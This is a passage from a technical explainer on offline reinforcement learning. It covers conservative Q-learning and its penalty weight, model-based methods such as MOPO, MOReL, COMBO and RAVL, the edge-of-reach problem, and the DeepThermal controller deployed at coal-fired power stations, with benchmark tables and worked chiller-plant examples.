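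$C_r$ and $C_T$ measure the noise in rewards and transitions, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $G$ is the policy's improvement in the log's model. The first term is the possible loss from having too few records, and it halves when each state has four times as many. At a discount factor of 0.99, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000, so the guarantee is of little use as a numerical bound. The average covers the states the policy reaches in the log's model, which includes only states visited in the log.

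The researchers extended the lower bound to linear functions and to an idealized kind of wide network, but not to ordinary deep networks. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) bounds how far a related form of CQL can fall short of the best policy for more general functions. With the best weight on the squared error, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ rows, and the data need to cover only the best policy. The bound assumes that the chosen function class can represent both the best policy's values and the backups, which an operator can't verify from a log.

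### The 2020 benchmarks

CQL's original tests used D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CQL was usually close to the best earlier method on data from a single policy, and its large gains came on datasets that combined several policies.

| Robot and data | CQL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 92.5 | 53.0 |
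| Hopper, random and expert | 110.5 | 11.1 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 91.1 | 2.7 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 46.2 | 45.9 |
| Hopper, training history | 48.6 | 25.3 |
| Walker2d, training history | 26.7 | 11.3 |

CQL suits mixed data because it can raise the values of an expert's actions without first identifying which policy produced them. However, the last row may be unreliable. The paper lists the same scores for all five comparison methods on another Walker2d dataset as it does in this row, so one set is probably a copying error.

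In the medium-sized AntMaze tasks, CQL reached the goal in 54% to 61% of runs, while no earlier method exceeded 8%. Its results were less consistent on human demonstrations with the robotic hand. At opening a door, CQL scored 9.9 and imitation scored 0.5, but both scores are poor. On a dataset that mixed demonstrations of twirling a pen with runs of a policy imitating them, imitation scored 56.9 and CQL scored 40.3. On Atari games, CQL's advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 1% of an agent's training history, it scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, against 384 for the best alternative, but with 10%, an alternative scored higher than CQL in two of five games.

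These results established CQL as a standard baseline, but later methods soon matched it. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods on newer versions of the robot datasets. CQL averaged 67.3 over 15 of them, against 67.6 for TD3+BC and 68.9 for IQL.

The original study also compared predicted with actual returns, a more direct test of the lower bound. For each method, the researchers averaged the predicted value over logged states and subtracted the policy's actual discounted return. A negative difference means that the method underestimated its policy's return.

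| Hopper data | CQL | Plain penalty | BEAR | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |
| Training history | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |

CQL underestimated the policy's value in all three cases, but by much less than the plain penalty did. Adding a term that raises the value estimates of logged actions also improved control. On the medium data, the average return was 1,866 with that term and 1,028 without it. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 networks failed badly, which suggests that networks trained on the same narrow data can share inflated values. However, all three datasets come from one simulated robot, and the check averages over logged states rather than testing each one.

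### The cost of a wrong weight

The theory gives no usable value for $\alpha$, because $C$ is unknown for a real plant and the proofs don't cover ordinary deep networks. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implementers often fix $\alpha$ between 1 and 10, or tune it automatically during training.

The choice matters a lot in the setpoint example. Maximizing the return minus $\alpha D(s)$ gives a policy that chooses 48°F with probability $0.1 + 0.09/\alpha$, capped at 1.

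| $\alpha$ | Share of decisions at 48°F |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 100% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 5 | 12% |

At $\alpha = 5$, the controller copies the operator almost exactly, even though the log holds 40 records of the better setpoint. A very small $\alpha$ could leave 52°F with the highest estimated value if a network overvalues that setpoint. This problem doesn't appear here because the averages are exact.

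The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on the units of the reward. If a designer records energy in kilowatt-hours instead of megawatt-hours, every Q-value becomes 1,000 times larger, and the same $\alpha$ has far less effect. Adding a constant to every reward changes TD3+BC's behavior but not CQL's penalty, because both terms of the penalty shift by the same amount.

One version of CQL adjusts $\alpha$ automatically during training. The designer sets a threshold $\tau$ for the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average logged value. Training raises $\alpha$ when the difference exceeds $\tau$ and lowers it toward zero otherwise. On one AntMaze dataset, the success rate was 53% with this method and 21% with $\alpha$ fixed at 5.

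But the threshold needs tuning too. At $\tau = 2$, $\alpha$ sometimes climbed into the millions and Q-values fell to around −1,000,000. At $\tau = 10$, Q-values on some of the human demonstration datasets rose above 1,000,000, while $\tau = 5$ kept them low. The researchers chose among these settings by looking at predicted Q-values on logged pairs, without running the policies. An operator can do the same with a plant's log to catch runaway values, but can't use this check to distinguish a suitable penalty from one that is somewhat too strong.

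### Milder penalties

CQL is strong on mixed data, but its performance can fall when little of that data comes from a good policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) mixed random and expert steps into datasets of one million steps. As the random share rose from 50% to 90%, CQL's performance fell on both robots tested. Even at 90%, the dataset contained 100,000 expert steps, but the random steps dominated training. Infrastructure logs would present the same problem if the operator found the best setpoint on only a few shifts.

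The remedy first groups similar rows with a clustering algorithm. Training then samples rows from small groups more often and gives them more weight. Because a rare good action may have equally rare and overvalued neighbors, the method also strengthens CQL's penalty around rows from small groups.

Zhang and colleagues also weakened the penalty overall by raising the Q-values of logged actions with a weight of $1+\delta$ instead of 1. The policy's estimated value remains a lower bound on its true value if $\delta$ stays below $D(s)$ and $\alpha$ is large enough. Their experiments used a constant $\delta$, which isn't guaranteed to stay below $D(s)$. When $\delta$ was too large, Q-values grew without limit and the policy received almost no reward, and when it was too small, the policy was overcautious. The combined method scored 96.8 on Hopper's medium data, against 58.0 for CQL, but on Walker2d's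 expert data it scored 108.3, against 153.9 for CQL.

Lyu and colleagues introduced *mildly conservative Q-learning* (MCQ), which trains the values of untried actions toward a target instead of pushing them down indefinitely. They argue that CQL can make values drop sharply at the edge of the data, which hampers learning about nearby logged actions. In the exact version of MCQ, an untried action gets the value of the best logged action in that state minus a tiny amount, so it can never rank first but its value doesn't collapse.

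In practice, the learner can't reliably tell which actions are untried. It draws an action from the current policy and trains its value toward a pseudo-target $y'$, the highest Q-value among ten actions from a generative model of the operator. The full loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\,a\sim\pi}\big[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\big],$$

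where $y$ is the ordinary backup target. For the two logged setpoints, ten draws include 48°F 65% of the time, so $y'$ averages 11.3. If the network values the untried 52°F at 14, training pulls it toward 11.3, below the 12 of the best logged setpoint, and no further.

The exact version guarantees a policy at least as good as the operator's. In 2024 the researchers corrected an error in its definition, which they say barely affects the theory and leaves the practical algorithm unchanged. For the practical version, they prove that the pseudo-target exceeds the best logged value by at most

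$$\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N\big)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $N$ is the number of draws, $r_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and $\epsilon$, which must be below one half, is the generative model's error. With ten draws and an error of 1%, this is 18% of the largest possible value. With the 31% error that Gao, Wang and colleagues measured on one mixed grid log, it is more than 99.9%, which is no protection at all.

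MCQ averaged 79.2 on the 15 datasets where CQL averaged 67.3. Its average gains were largest on data from random and partly trained policies. On random Hopper data, for example, it scored 31.8 against CQL's 7.9. On expert data, it scored about 15 points higher than CQL on Hopper but slightly lower on the other two robots. Part of MCQ's lead may come from tuning, because the team tuned its weight $\lambda$. Values between 0.7 and 1 usually worked, but the Q-values collapsed at 0.5 or below. MCQ therefore still has a weight to tune, as CQL does, though its useful range is narrower.

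Later variants also try to make the penalty more selective. *ACL-QL* (2024) trains two functions that set its strength for each state-action pair, so that good transitions keep higher values than bad ones. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses multi-step backups, which reduce the learned policy's influence on the estimates and keep training stable even at a small $\alpha$.

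### Tuning without live trials

Many benchmark studies choose training settings by running each policy in a simulator, but plant operators without a simulator can't do this. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, tested whether policies could be ranked by their average Q-value at the end of training instead. The researchers trained many policies on the same log with different settings and compared this ranking with the policies' performance in simulation. The rank correlation was 0.67, high enough to shortlist a few policies for trial but too low to pick one outright.

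If $\alpha$ is among the settings, ranking them by average Q-value would also tend to favor the least conservative controller, whether or not it performs well, because a smaller $\alpha$ raises the Q-values by design.

Another check compares the predicted value at the start of a run with the returns in the log. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) applied this check to four algorithms and found that CQL was the most effective at limiting overestimation. The check can reveal large overestimates, but it can't distinguish a moderate overestimate from a moderate improvement, because the logged returns come from the old policy and a better controller should have a higher predicted value.

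*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a similar problem in setting the weight that trades reward against safety costs. When the weight was fixed, too small a value led policies to ignore the cost limit, and too large a value sacrificed reward. The method instead chooses among several candidate weights during offline training, shifting toward those that do better. A similar scheme for CQL's $\alpha$ would still need a trustworthy offline measure of which value does better, which inflated Q-values make hard to obtain.

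### Power caps for processors

In *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency*, Raj, Perarnau and colleagues (2026) tested CQL on real hardware. Their controller caps the power that a server's processors may draw. Programs that spend much of their time waiting for memory lose little speed under a lower cap, while those that compute constantly lose more.

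Every second, the controller reads the program's rate of progress, the power draw and three measures of processor activity, then picks one of 16 power caps between 78 and 165 watts. The reward is the cube of progress divided by power, rescaled for each program. To build the log, the team ran benchmark programs while choosing caps at random, so every cap had some coverage. The log had only 1,291 rows, or about 22 minutes of data. The team trained a small network on this log with $\alpha = 0.1$.

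Over 12 programs, the controller used 20% less energy than a server without a cap and took 7.4% longer. The best alternative was a conventional controller tuned separately for each program, which saved 8.5% with a 6.3% slowdown. But the study also measured runs at the lowest cap, which saved about 21% on average with a 13.5% slowdown. The learned controller's advantage over always using the lowest cap was therefore speed, since it saved about the same energy with roughly half the slowdown.

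Six of the programs were absent from the training data. The controller saved between 27% and 34% on four of them, but these were variants of a memory test that had supplied some of the training data. On the two less familiar programs, it saved 1% and 8%. Raj and colleagues suspect that programs like these needed to be in the training set.

They recommend an $\alpha$ above 0.3 for larger datasets. In CQL's theory, the required $\alpha$ falls with more data, so this advice makes sense only if larger datasets also introduce new kinds of error, for instance by covering a wider range of programs.

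Raj and colleagues also state that no mainstream reinforcement learning algorithm, including CQL, can take an action absent from its training data. This is true of their controller only in the sense that it can't choose a cap outside its list of 16. The network produces a Q-value for every cap on the list, whether or not the log contains that cap. If the log had not included the 78-watt cap, the network would still have assigned it a Q-value, and the controller would have chosen it whenever that value was the highest. CQL's penalty makes this less likely, but it doesn't remove the cap from the list the way BCQ's cutoff would.

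The controller also takes actions that are untried in the current state, which is the sense that matters for extrapolation error. Its five readings almost never repeat exactly, and each logged state comes with only one of the 16 caps, so the other 15 are untried there. The network has to estimate their values from similar states, which is much easier because the caps were sampled at random. Raj and colleagues report that the test runs also produced states that did not occur in training. In those states, the controller also applied the cap with the highest Q-value, although training had never applied the penalty there.

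## Learned models with a penalty for uncertainty

CQL applies its penalty only in states from the log. Model-based offline learning fits a model of the plant to the log and trains the policy partly on the model's predictions. The model can generate states outside the log, so training can extend the penalty to some of them. The model also adds a new source of error, because it may be wrong where the log has little data, and training for high reward tends to select actions whose results the model predicts too favorably.

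### Imagined runs

Most of these methods build on MBPO, an online learning algorithm that *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adapted to fixed logs. Several networks first learn to predict the reward and the next state from the current state and action, which is ordinary supervised learning on the rows of the log. The learner then picks a logged state, lets the current policy choose an action, and takes the model's prediction as the next state. It continues from there for a few steps, often no more than five, and stores the predicted rows. An actor-critic algorithm trains on a mixture of predicted and logged rows, and the learner then generates new rows with the updated policy.

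In the chilled-water plant, a run might start from a mild afternoon in the logs, with 44°F water. The policy raises the setpoint to 46, 48 and then 50°F, and the model predicts the energy use and humidity at each step. The training data now includes rows for 50°F water, so the Q-network no longer has to estimate that action's value without a training target. But the model was also trained without data at 50°F, so the extrapolation has moved from the Q-network to the model.

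Yu and colleagues expected a learned model to help because supervised learning is more stable than value learning, whose targets depend on the network's own estimates. Their results partly support this. On Hopper's training-history data, MBPO without a penalty scored 49.8, while a standard model-free algorithm scored 1.9. But on data from a single half-trained policy, MBPO scored 4.9.

### MOPO's penalized reward

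MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward of each imagined step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the weight. With the right $u$ and $\lambda$, the penalized total in the model is a lower bound on the policy's real total.

To see why, let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's true expected discounted total and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total in the model. Write $p_M$ for the true transition probabilities, $\hat p$ for the model's, and $\hat{\mathbb E}_\pi$ for an average over runs of the policy in the model. The gap is a sum over the steps of those runs:

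$$\begin{aligned}
\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) &= \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big],\\
G(s,a) &= \mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat p}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb E_{s'\sim p_M}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].
\end{aligned}$$

$G$ is the change in expected value caused by one wrong prediction of the next state. Nobody can compute it, because it depends on the policy's true values $V^\pi$. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. So if $u(s,a)$ is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state probabilities, $|G|$ is at most $u/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ then gives

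$$J(\pi) \ge \hat{\mathbb E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, this $\lambda$ is 99. For a model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, the penalty would be 0.99 per step, almost the entire maximum reward.

The policy $\hat\pi$ that does best under the penalized reward satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi\Big\{J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\hat{\mathbb E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big\}.$$

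This bound has the same form as the one Jin and colleagues proved, with twice the total penalty along the comparison policy's path, but here the path is simulated in the model. The model learned from the behavior policy's data, so that policy's total penalty should be small, and MOPO should do at least about as well as the operator. It can do better by going outside the log's coverage where the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

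All of this assumes that $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. In the version that Yu and colleagues ran, each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and $u$ is the largest predicted spread. They say that this estimate lacks theoretical guarantees, and they treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in methods of this type as usually measuring how much the networks disagree, which separates ignorance from natural randomness. The original spread-based penalty does not separate them, so a setpoint with 10,000 records and variable outcomes can get a larger penalty than an untried one for which every network predicts a steady result.

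MOPO did best on varied data. It scored 67.5 on Hopper's training-history data, where the best model-free method scored 11.8. On data from a half-trained Walker2d policy, it scored 17.8, against 81.3 for a behavior-constraint method. Yu and colleagues suspect that the logged actions in such data vary too little for the model to generalize, and most infrastructure logs vary even less.

*MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization* also tests whether the method can learn behavior missing from its log. One test took the training history of a HalfCheetah that had learned to run and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping while running. The best logged run scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO scored 4,017, MBPO without a penalty 2,971, and the best method without a model 1,070. In a second test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees using a log of running straight ahead.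 MOPO scored 2,531, only modestly above the best logged run (2,312) and the best method without a model (2,333), but MBPO scored 14. So the model made the new behavior possible in the jumping task, and the penalty prevented failure in the angled-running task.

### MOReL's absorbing state

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a graded penalty. It treats a state-action pair as known if the model's next-state probabilities can be guaranteed to be within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true ones, and as unknown otherwise. An unknown pair sends the simulated run to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and earns a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

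In a plant whose reward is minus its energy use, setting $\kappa$ to zero would make HALT look better than any real operating state, and the policy would learn to seek out unfamiliar conditions. The theory sets $\kappa$ to the largest possible magnitude of the reward. If the plant never uses more than 60 kWh in a five-minute step, $\kappa$ is 60 and HALT is worth −6,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with about −3,000 for normal operation.

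Under MOPO, a policy can take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar conditions, paying the penalty only for those steps. MOReL allows no return. In exchange, its bound shows how soon trouble starts. Let $T$ be the number of steps before the best policy $\pi^*$ first meets an unknown pair. Leaving out errors in planning and in the distribution of starting states,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big].$$

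With a discount factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps, the second term is about 11 times $R_{\max}$ if the best policy stays in known states for a day, and 177 times $R_{\max}$ if it stays there for an hour. If the plant starts in an unknown state, the term is 200 times $R_{\max}$, the largest possible difference in value between two policies. The first term exceeds that maximum unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.5%.

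Nobody can verify the guarantee on $\alpha$ for a neural network, so the practical version trains four networks with different starting weights and marks a state-action pair as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. On the D4RL robot datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4, against 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. When Kidambi and colleagues trained policies in the model without HALT, the policies often did as well as earlier offline methods at first, but on three of the four robots their performance could fall quickly after a few hundred training rounds. With HALT, learning was stable, and the value predicted by the pessimistic model never rose much above the real value.

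HALT discourages a policy from driving the plant into unfamiliar conditions, but it gives little guidance on what to do if the weather or a fault puts the plant there anyway. Every action in an unknown state leads to HALT, so the actions' values differ only in the immediate reward.

### COMBO's penalty on imagined pairs

Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue that a method can do without uncertainty estimates, which they found inaccurate when a task demands new behavior. Their algorithm, *COMBO* (2021), applies CQL's penalty to the model's output instead:

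$$\begin{aligned}
\min_Q\;\; &\beta\Big(\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)\\
&+ \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_f}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the current policy visits in the model, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Training lowers Q-values on those pairs and raises them on logged pairs. The backup targets $y$ come from a mixture $d_f$, in which a fraction $f$ of the rows are logged and the rest are generated by the model.

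Unlike in CQL, the first average in the penalty uses imagined states, so the penalty covers unvisited states that the model reaches. How far the model gets from the logged states depends on the length of its runs. In the example plant, a five-step run lasts 25 minutes, which is too short to get from a logged 90°F afternoon to a 104°F one with a failed chiller, even if the model could predict weather and breakdowns.

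The change also lowers the value of accurate predictions, because the penalty depends on whether a pair is imagined and not on whether the model is right about it. COMBO nevertheless had the highest score on 9 of 12 D4RL datasets in the original tests. "COMBO: Conservative Offline Model-Based Policy Optimization" also proves that the method's Q-values can be less pessimistic than CQL's while remaining a lower bound.

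### When every network agrees and is wrong

MOReL's cutoff, like most later versions of MOPO's penalty, relies on networks disagreeing where they are wrong. They can be expected to do so because they start from different random weights, and training pulls their predictions together only where there is logged data. In an example from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026), the log covered only one of two possible actions, and an ensemble's disagreement was about ten times larger on the other one.

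In tests on more complex systems, the penalty also tracks the model's error, but imperfectly. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with the model's true error during imagined Hopper runs, and the variance across the ensemble matched it most closely. The penalties tracked error better than they tracked distance from the data. This suits MOPO's theory, which requires an estimate of error, but it means that a low penalty doesn't show that a state is close to the data.

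The correlation between disagreement and error also weakens as a run gets longer. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examined 9,400 predictions of a scene with a moving block, all within the range of the training data. The rank correlation was 0.56 one step ahead and about 0.2 at 11 to 15 steps. Pooling all the steps hid this decline because disagreement and error both grow over time. In the pooled data, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

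Disagreement can fail to reveal an error when all the networks learn the same wrong pattern from the log. Suppose the chillers in the example plant reached their setpoint in every row of the log. Five networks trained on it learn that water leaves the chillers at the setpoint. For a 104°F afternoon with one chiller out of service, they predict 43.9, 44.0, 44.0, 44.1 and 44.1°F. But the remaining chiller can't carry the load, and the water leaves at 55°F. The predictions differ by at most 0.2 degrees, but all are about 11 degrees too low. Training each network on a different random sample of rows would not help, because no sample contains a failed chiller.

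Real plant data can easily produce an error that every network in an ensemble shares. Luo and colleagues' networks ignored the setpoint altogether, so each network in an ensemble of them would predict the same energy use for 44°F water as for 52°F water, and disagreement would not reveal the error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, accordingly advises treating disagreement as a proxy for one kind of uncertainty, not as a complete anomaly score. The proxy is still useful enough that *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a MOPO-style penalty to train controllers for real robots.

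### The edge of reach

Imagined runs are short because each step starts from the previous prediction, so errors accumulate. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) points out that shortening the runs makes the learner depend more on the Q-network's own estimates for everything after them, so more bias builds up in those estimates.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that short runs can also make values explode, even with a perfect model. Suppose the setpoint is part of the plant's state and can change by at most 1°F per step. The logged states have setpoints from 44 to 46°F, and imagined runs last two steps. A run can reach 47°F after one step and 48°F after two. The row that goes from 47 to 48°F needs a Q-value at 48°F for its target. But every run that reaches 48°F stops there, so no row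 starts at 48°F and training never corrects that Q-value.

Sims and colleagues call such a state *edge-of-reach*, meaning that some policy can reach it in the last step of a run but none can reach it earlier. If runs have $L$ steps and the value at such a state is wrong by $\epsilon$, the backups add an error of $\gamma^{L-t}\epsilon$ to the value at step $t$. With five-step runs and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 1,000 at the last step adds 990 to the value at step 4 and 961 at step 1. The policy then shifts toward the overvalued states. Because the same network produces all the values, raising some can raise the untrained ones again, which is the feedback loop from the earlier example with a tripping plant.

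The learner now tries the policy's own actions, at least in the model, so the inflated values occur in states that no training row starts from, rather than for untried actions in logged states.

To test this, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the exact simulator and kept everything else the same, including the short runs. An exact model has no uncertainty, so uncertainty penalties become zero, and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical. They ran this common procedure and compared it with MOBILE, a leading method of this type, which used a learned model. They propose RAVL as a remedy. The table averages results over three datasets for each robot.

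| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Performance on Walker2d fell almost to zero when the model had no errors. Without a penalty, Q-values in the learned model rose above $10^{10}$. At a discount factor of 0.99, Q-values that large would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the imagined rewards averaged between 2 and 5 and were no higher than the real ones. This rules out the usual explanation that the policy finds states where the model predicts impossibly high rewards.

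The researchers then isolated the cause in a small two-dimensional world where each action simply moves the agent. Runs started inside a square and lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to drift toward states it had not observed, and its performance collapsed after about 160 rounds. By then it headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Using the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled, prevented the collapse.

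No operator knows those correct values. RAVL therefore trains $N$ Q-networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big), \qquad n = 1,\dots,N.$$

The networks tend to agree on states they have trained on and differ on edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers values most on the edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues used 10 networks for most datasets. In the CQL study, the lowest estimate from 20 networks was still enormously too high. Unlike that method, RAVL includes a term that pushes the networks to differ, and its imagined rows already cover the policy's own actions, so the minimum has less to correct.

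RAVL, which uses a learned model, averaged 77 on 12 datasets, compared with 80 for MOBILE, 70 for MOPO, 67 for COMBO and 62 for CQL. EDAC, which uses the same kind of Q-ensemble without a learned model, averaged 76. So the model raised the average score on these robots by only about a point, although it added between 12 and 14 points on two of the HalfCheetah datasets.

These results suggest that uncertainty penalties have often worked because they also penalize edge-of-reach states, which their designers did not intend. The model's uncertainty is usually higher far from the log, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. In three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks was between 0.27 and 0.49. An operator who improves the plant model and changes nothing else could therefore end up with a worse controller, because the penalty shrinks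 while the runs stay short.

The finding has limits. An engineer with an exact simulator could just use full-length runs, and learned models of these robots are already very accurate over a few steps. A plant model may have large errors as well as edge-of-reach states, and Sims and colleagues suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty in that case. The exact-model test is also weaker evidence about MOReL and COMBO, because Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL's policies with a different algorithm from the one tested, and COMBO's penalty does not disappear when the model is exact. Sims and colleagues still argue that COMBO overlooks the same problem.

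Longer runs also weaken the effect, because the final value counts for less. At a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Ni and colleagues rely on runs of 64 to 512 steps in a method that has no penalty.

### DeepThermal

DeepThermal applied a learned model with an uncertainty penalty to coal-fired power stations in China. Such a plant grinds coal to powder and burns it in a boiler to make steam, which drives a turbine. Air and coal enter the burner at 20 to 48 points, and operators set the air valves so that one large fireball forms in the center. Combustion involves 70 to 100 main control variables. Modern units already reach an efficiency of 90% to 94%, but half a percent more would save a 600-megawatt unit over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

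Zhan, Xu and colleagues used one to two years of logs from each plant and left out older data because the equipment had changed. They started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables, and merged those with similar functions. This left 100 to 170 state readings and 30 to 50 actions. Each log had one row every 20 to 30 seconds, or one to two million rows in total. The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 80% and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 20%.

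They had no accurate simulator, so they trained one on the logs. It is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and its structure follows the plant's. One block predicts the state of the coal mills from their settings, the weather and the chemistry of the coal. Its output feeds a block for the burner, which feeds a block for the steam system. The simulator's typical error was less than half that of a standard recurrent network. But this error is calculated by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, so it doesn't measure how well the simulator predicts the results of actions that operators never took.

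The learning algorithm, MORE, puts each imagined row through two checks. The *sensitivity filter* adds small random noise to the state and action and measures how much the simulator's prediction varies. MORE discards the row if the variation exceeds a cutoff, which is a percentile of the same measure on logged pairs. The researchers' robot experiments used the 40th or 70th percentile, cutoffs that would also reject many real rows.

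The *density filter* then estimates how common the state-action pair is in the log, using a variational autoencoder like the one in BCQ, but trained on states and actions together. Rows above a density threshold $l_p$ keep their full reward. For a row with a lower density $p$, MORE reduces the reward $r$ to

$$\hat r = \frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l_p - p)}.$$

With $\kappa = 5$, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. Dividing the reward works as a penalty only because DeepThermal's rewards are positive. If a plant's reward were the negative of its energy use, the same formula would make unfamiliar actions look better.

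The two filters partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. If a simulator ignores a control variable, its predictions barely change when noise is added to that variable, so the sensitivity filter would pass rows where the variable has an untried value. The density filter can still detect those rows. Because the density filter only reduces the reward, MORE can use a prediction outside the data if the simulator appears stable there.

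Safety limits have a separate critic. It estimates the discounted total of *costs*, which are penalties for failing to meet the power demand or for leaving the permitted ranges of pressure and temperature, weighted by experts' judgment. Training maximizes

$$\min_{j=1,2} Q_{r_j}(s,a) - \lambda\,\big(Q_c(s,a) - l\big),$$

where the two $Q_r$ networks estimate reward, $Q_c$ estimates cost and $l$ is the limit. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. MORE uses the lower of two estimates for the reward only, because doing the same for the cost would make danger look smaller. However, the density penalty lowers only the reward and leaves the estimated cost of an unfamiliar action unchanged. The constraint also applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out a violation in a particular state.

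On the robot benchmarks, MORE beat MOPO on all three datasets collected by a single half-trained policy, most clearly on Walker2d, where its return was 3,649 against MOPO's 817. The two were roughly level on training-history data. MORE's advantage on single-policy data is encouraging for plants, because those data are closer to what operators have.

The team installed DeepThermal at four power stations and published results from two. In each test, operators adjusted the plant by hand according to the policy's recommendations, usually for 1 to 1.5 hours.

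| Station | Load | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 |

Other readings support the gains. In the 200-megawatt test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney, and nitrogen oxides fell by about 8%. But each figure in the table compares the highest efficiency reached during a test with the efficiency at its start. This comparison favors the controller because readings fluctuate, and there was no parallel period under the old control. The tests took place at ordinary loads, with operators carrying out every change, so they show that the advice was useful in normal operation. They don't show how useful it would be during faults or other conditions missing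 from the logs.

### Where the penalty acts

MOPO, MOReL, COMBO and MORE all use their penalties to shape the policy during training. Afterwards, the plant usually runs only the policy network, which turns sensor readings into an action. Its output has the same form whether the current state resembles thousands of logged rows or none. Yu, Thomas and colleagues warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in a situation it has not encountered.

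DeepThermal's control-room screen shows each current setting above the recommended one and colors the recommendation red or yellow if the two are far apart. The color doesn't reflect how much data supports the recommendation. If the policy extrapolates badly in an unfamiliar state and recommends a large change, the recommendation appears in red, which signals that the operator should adjust the setting.

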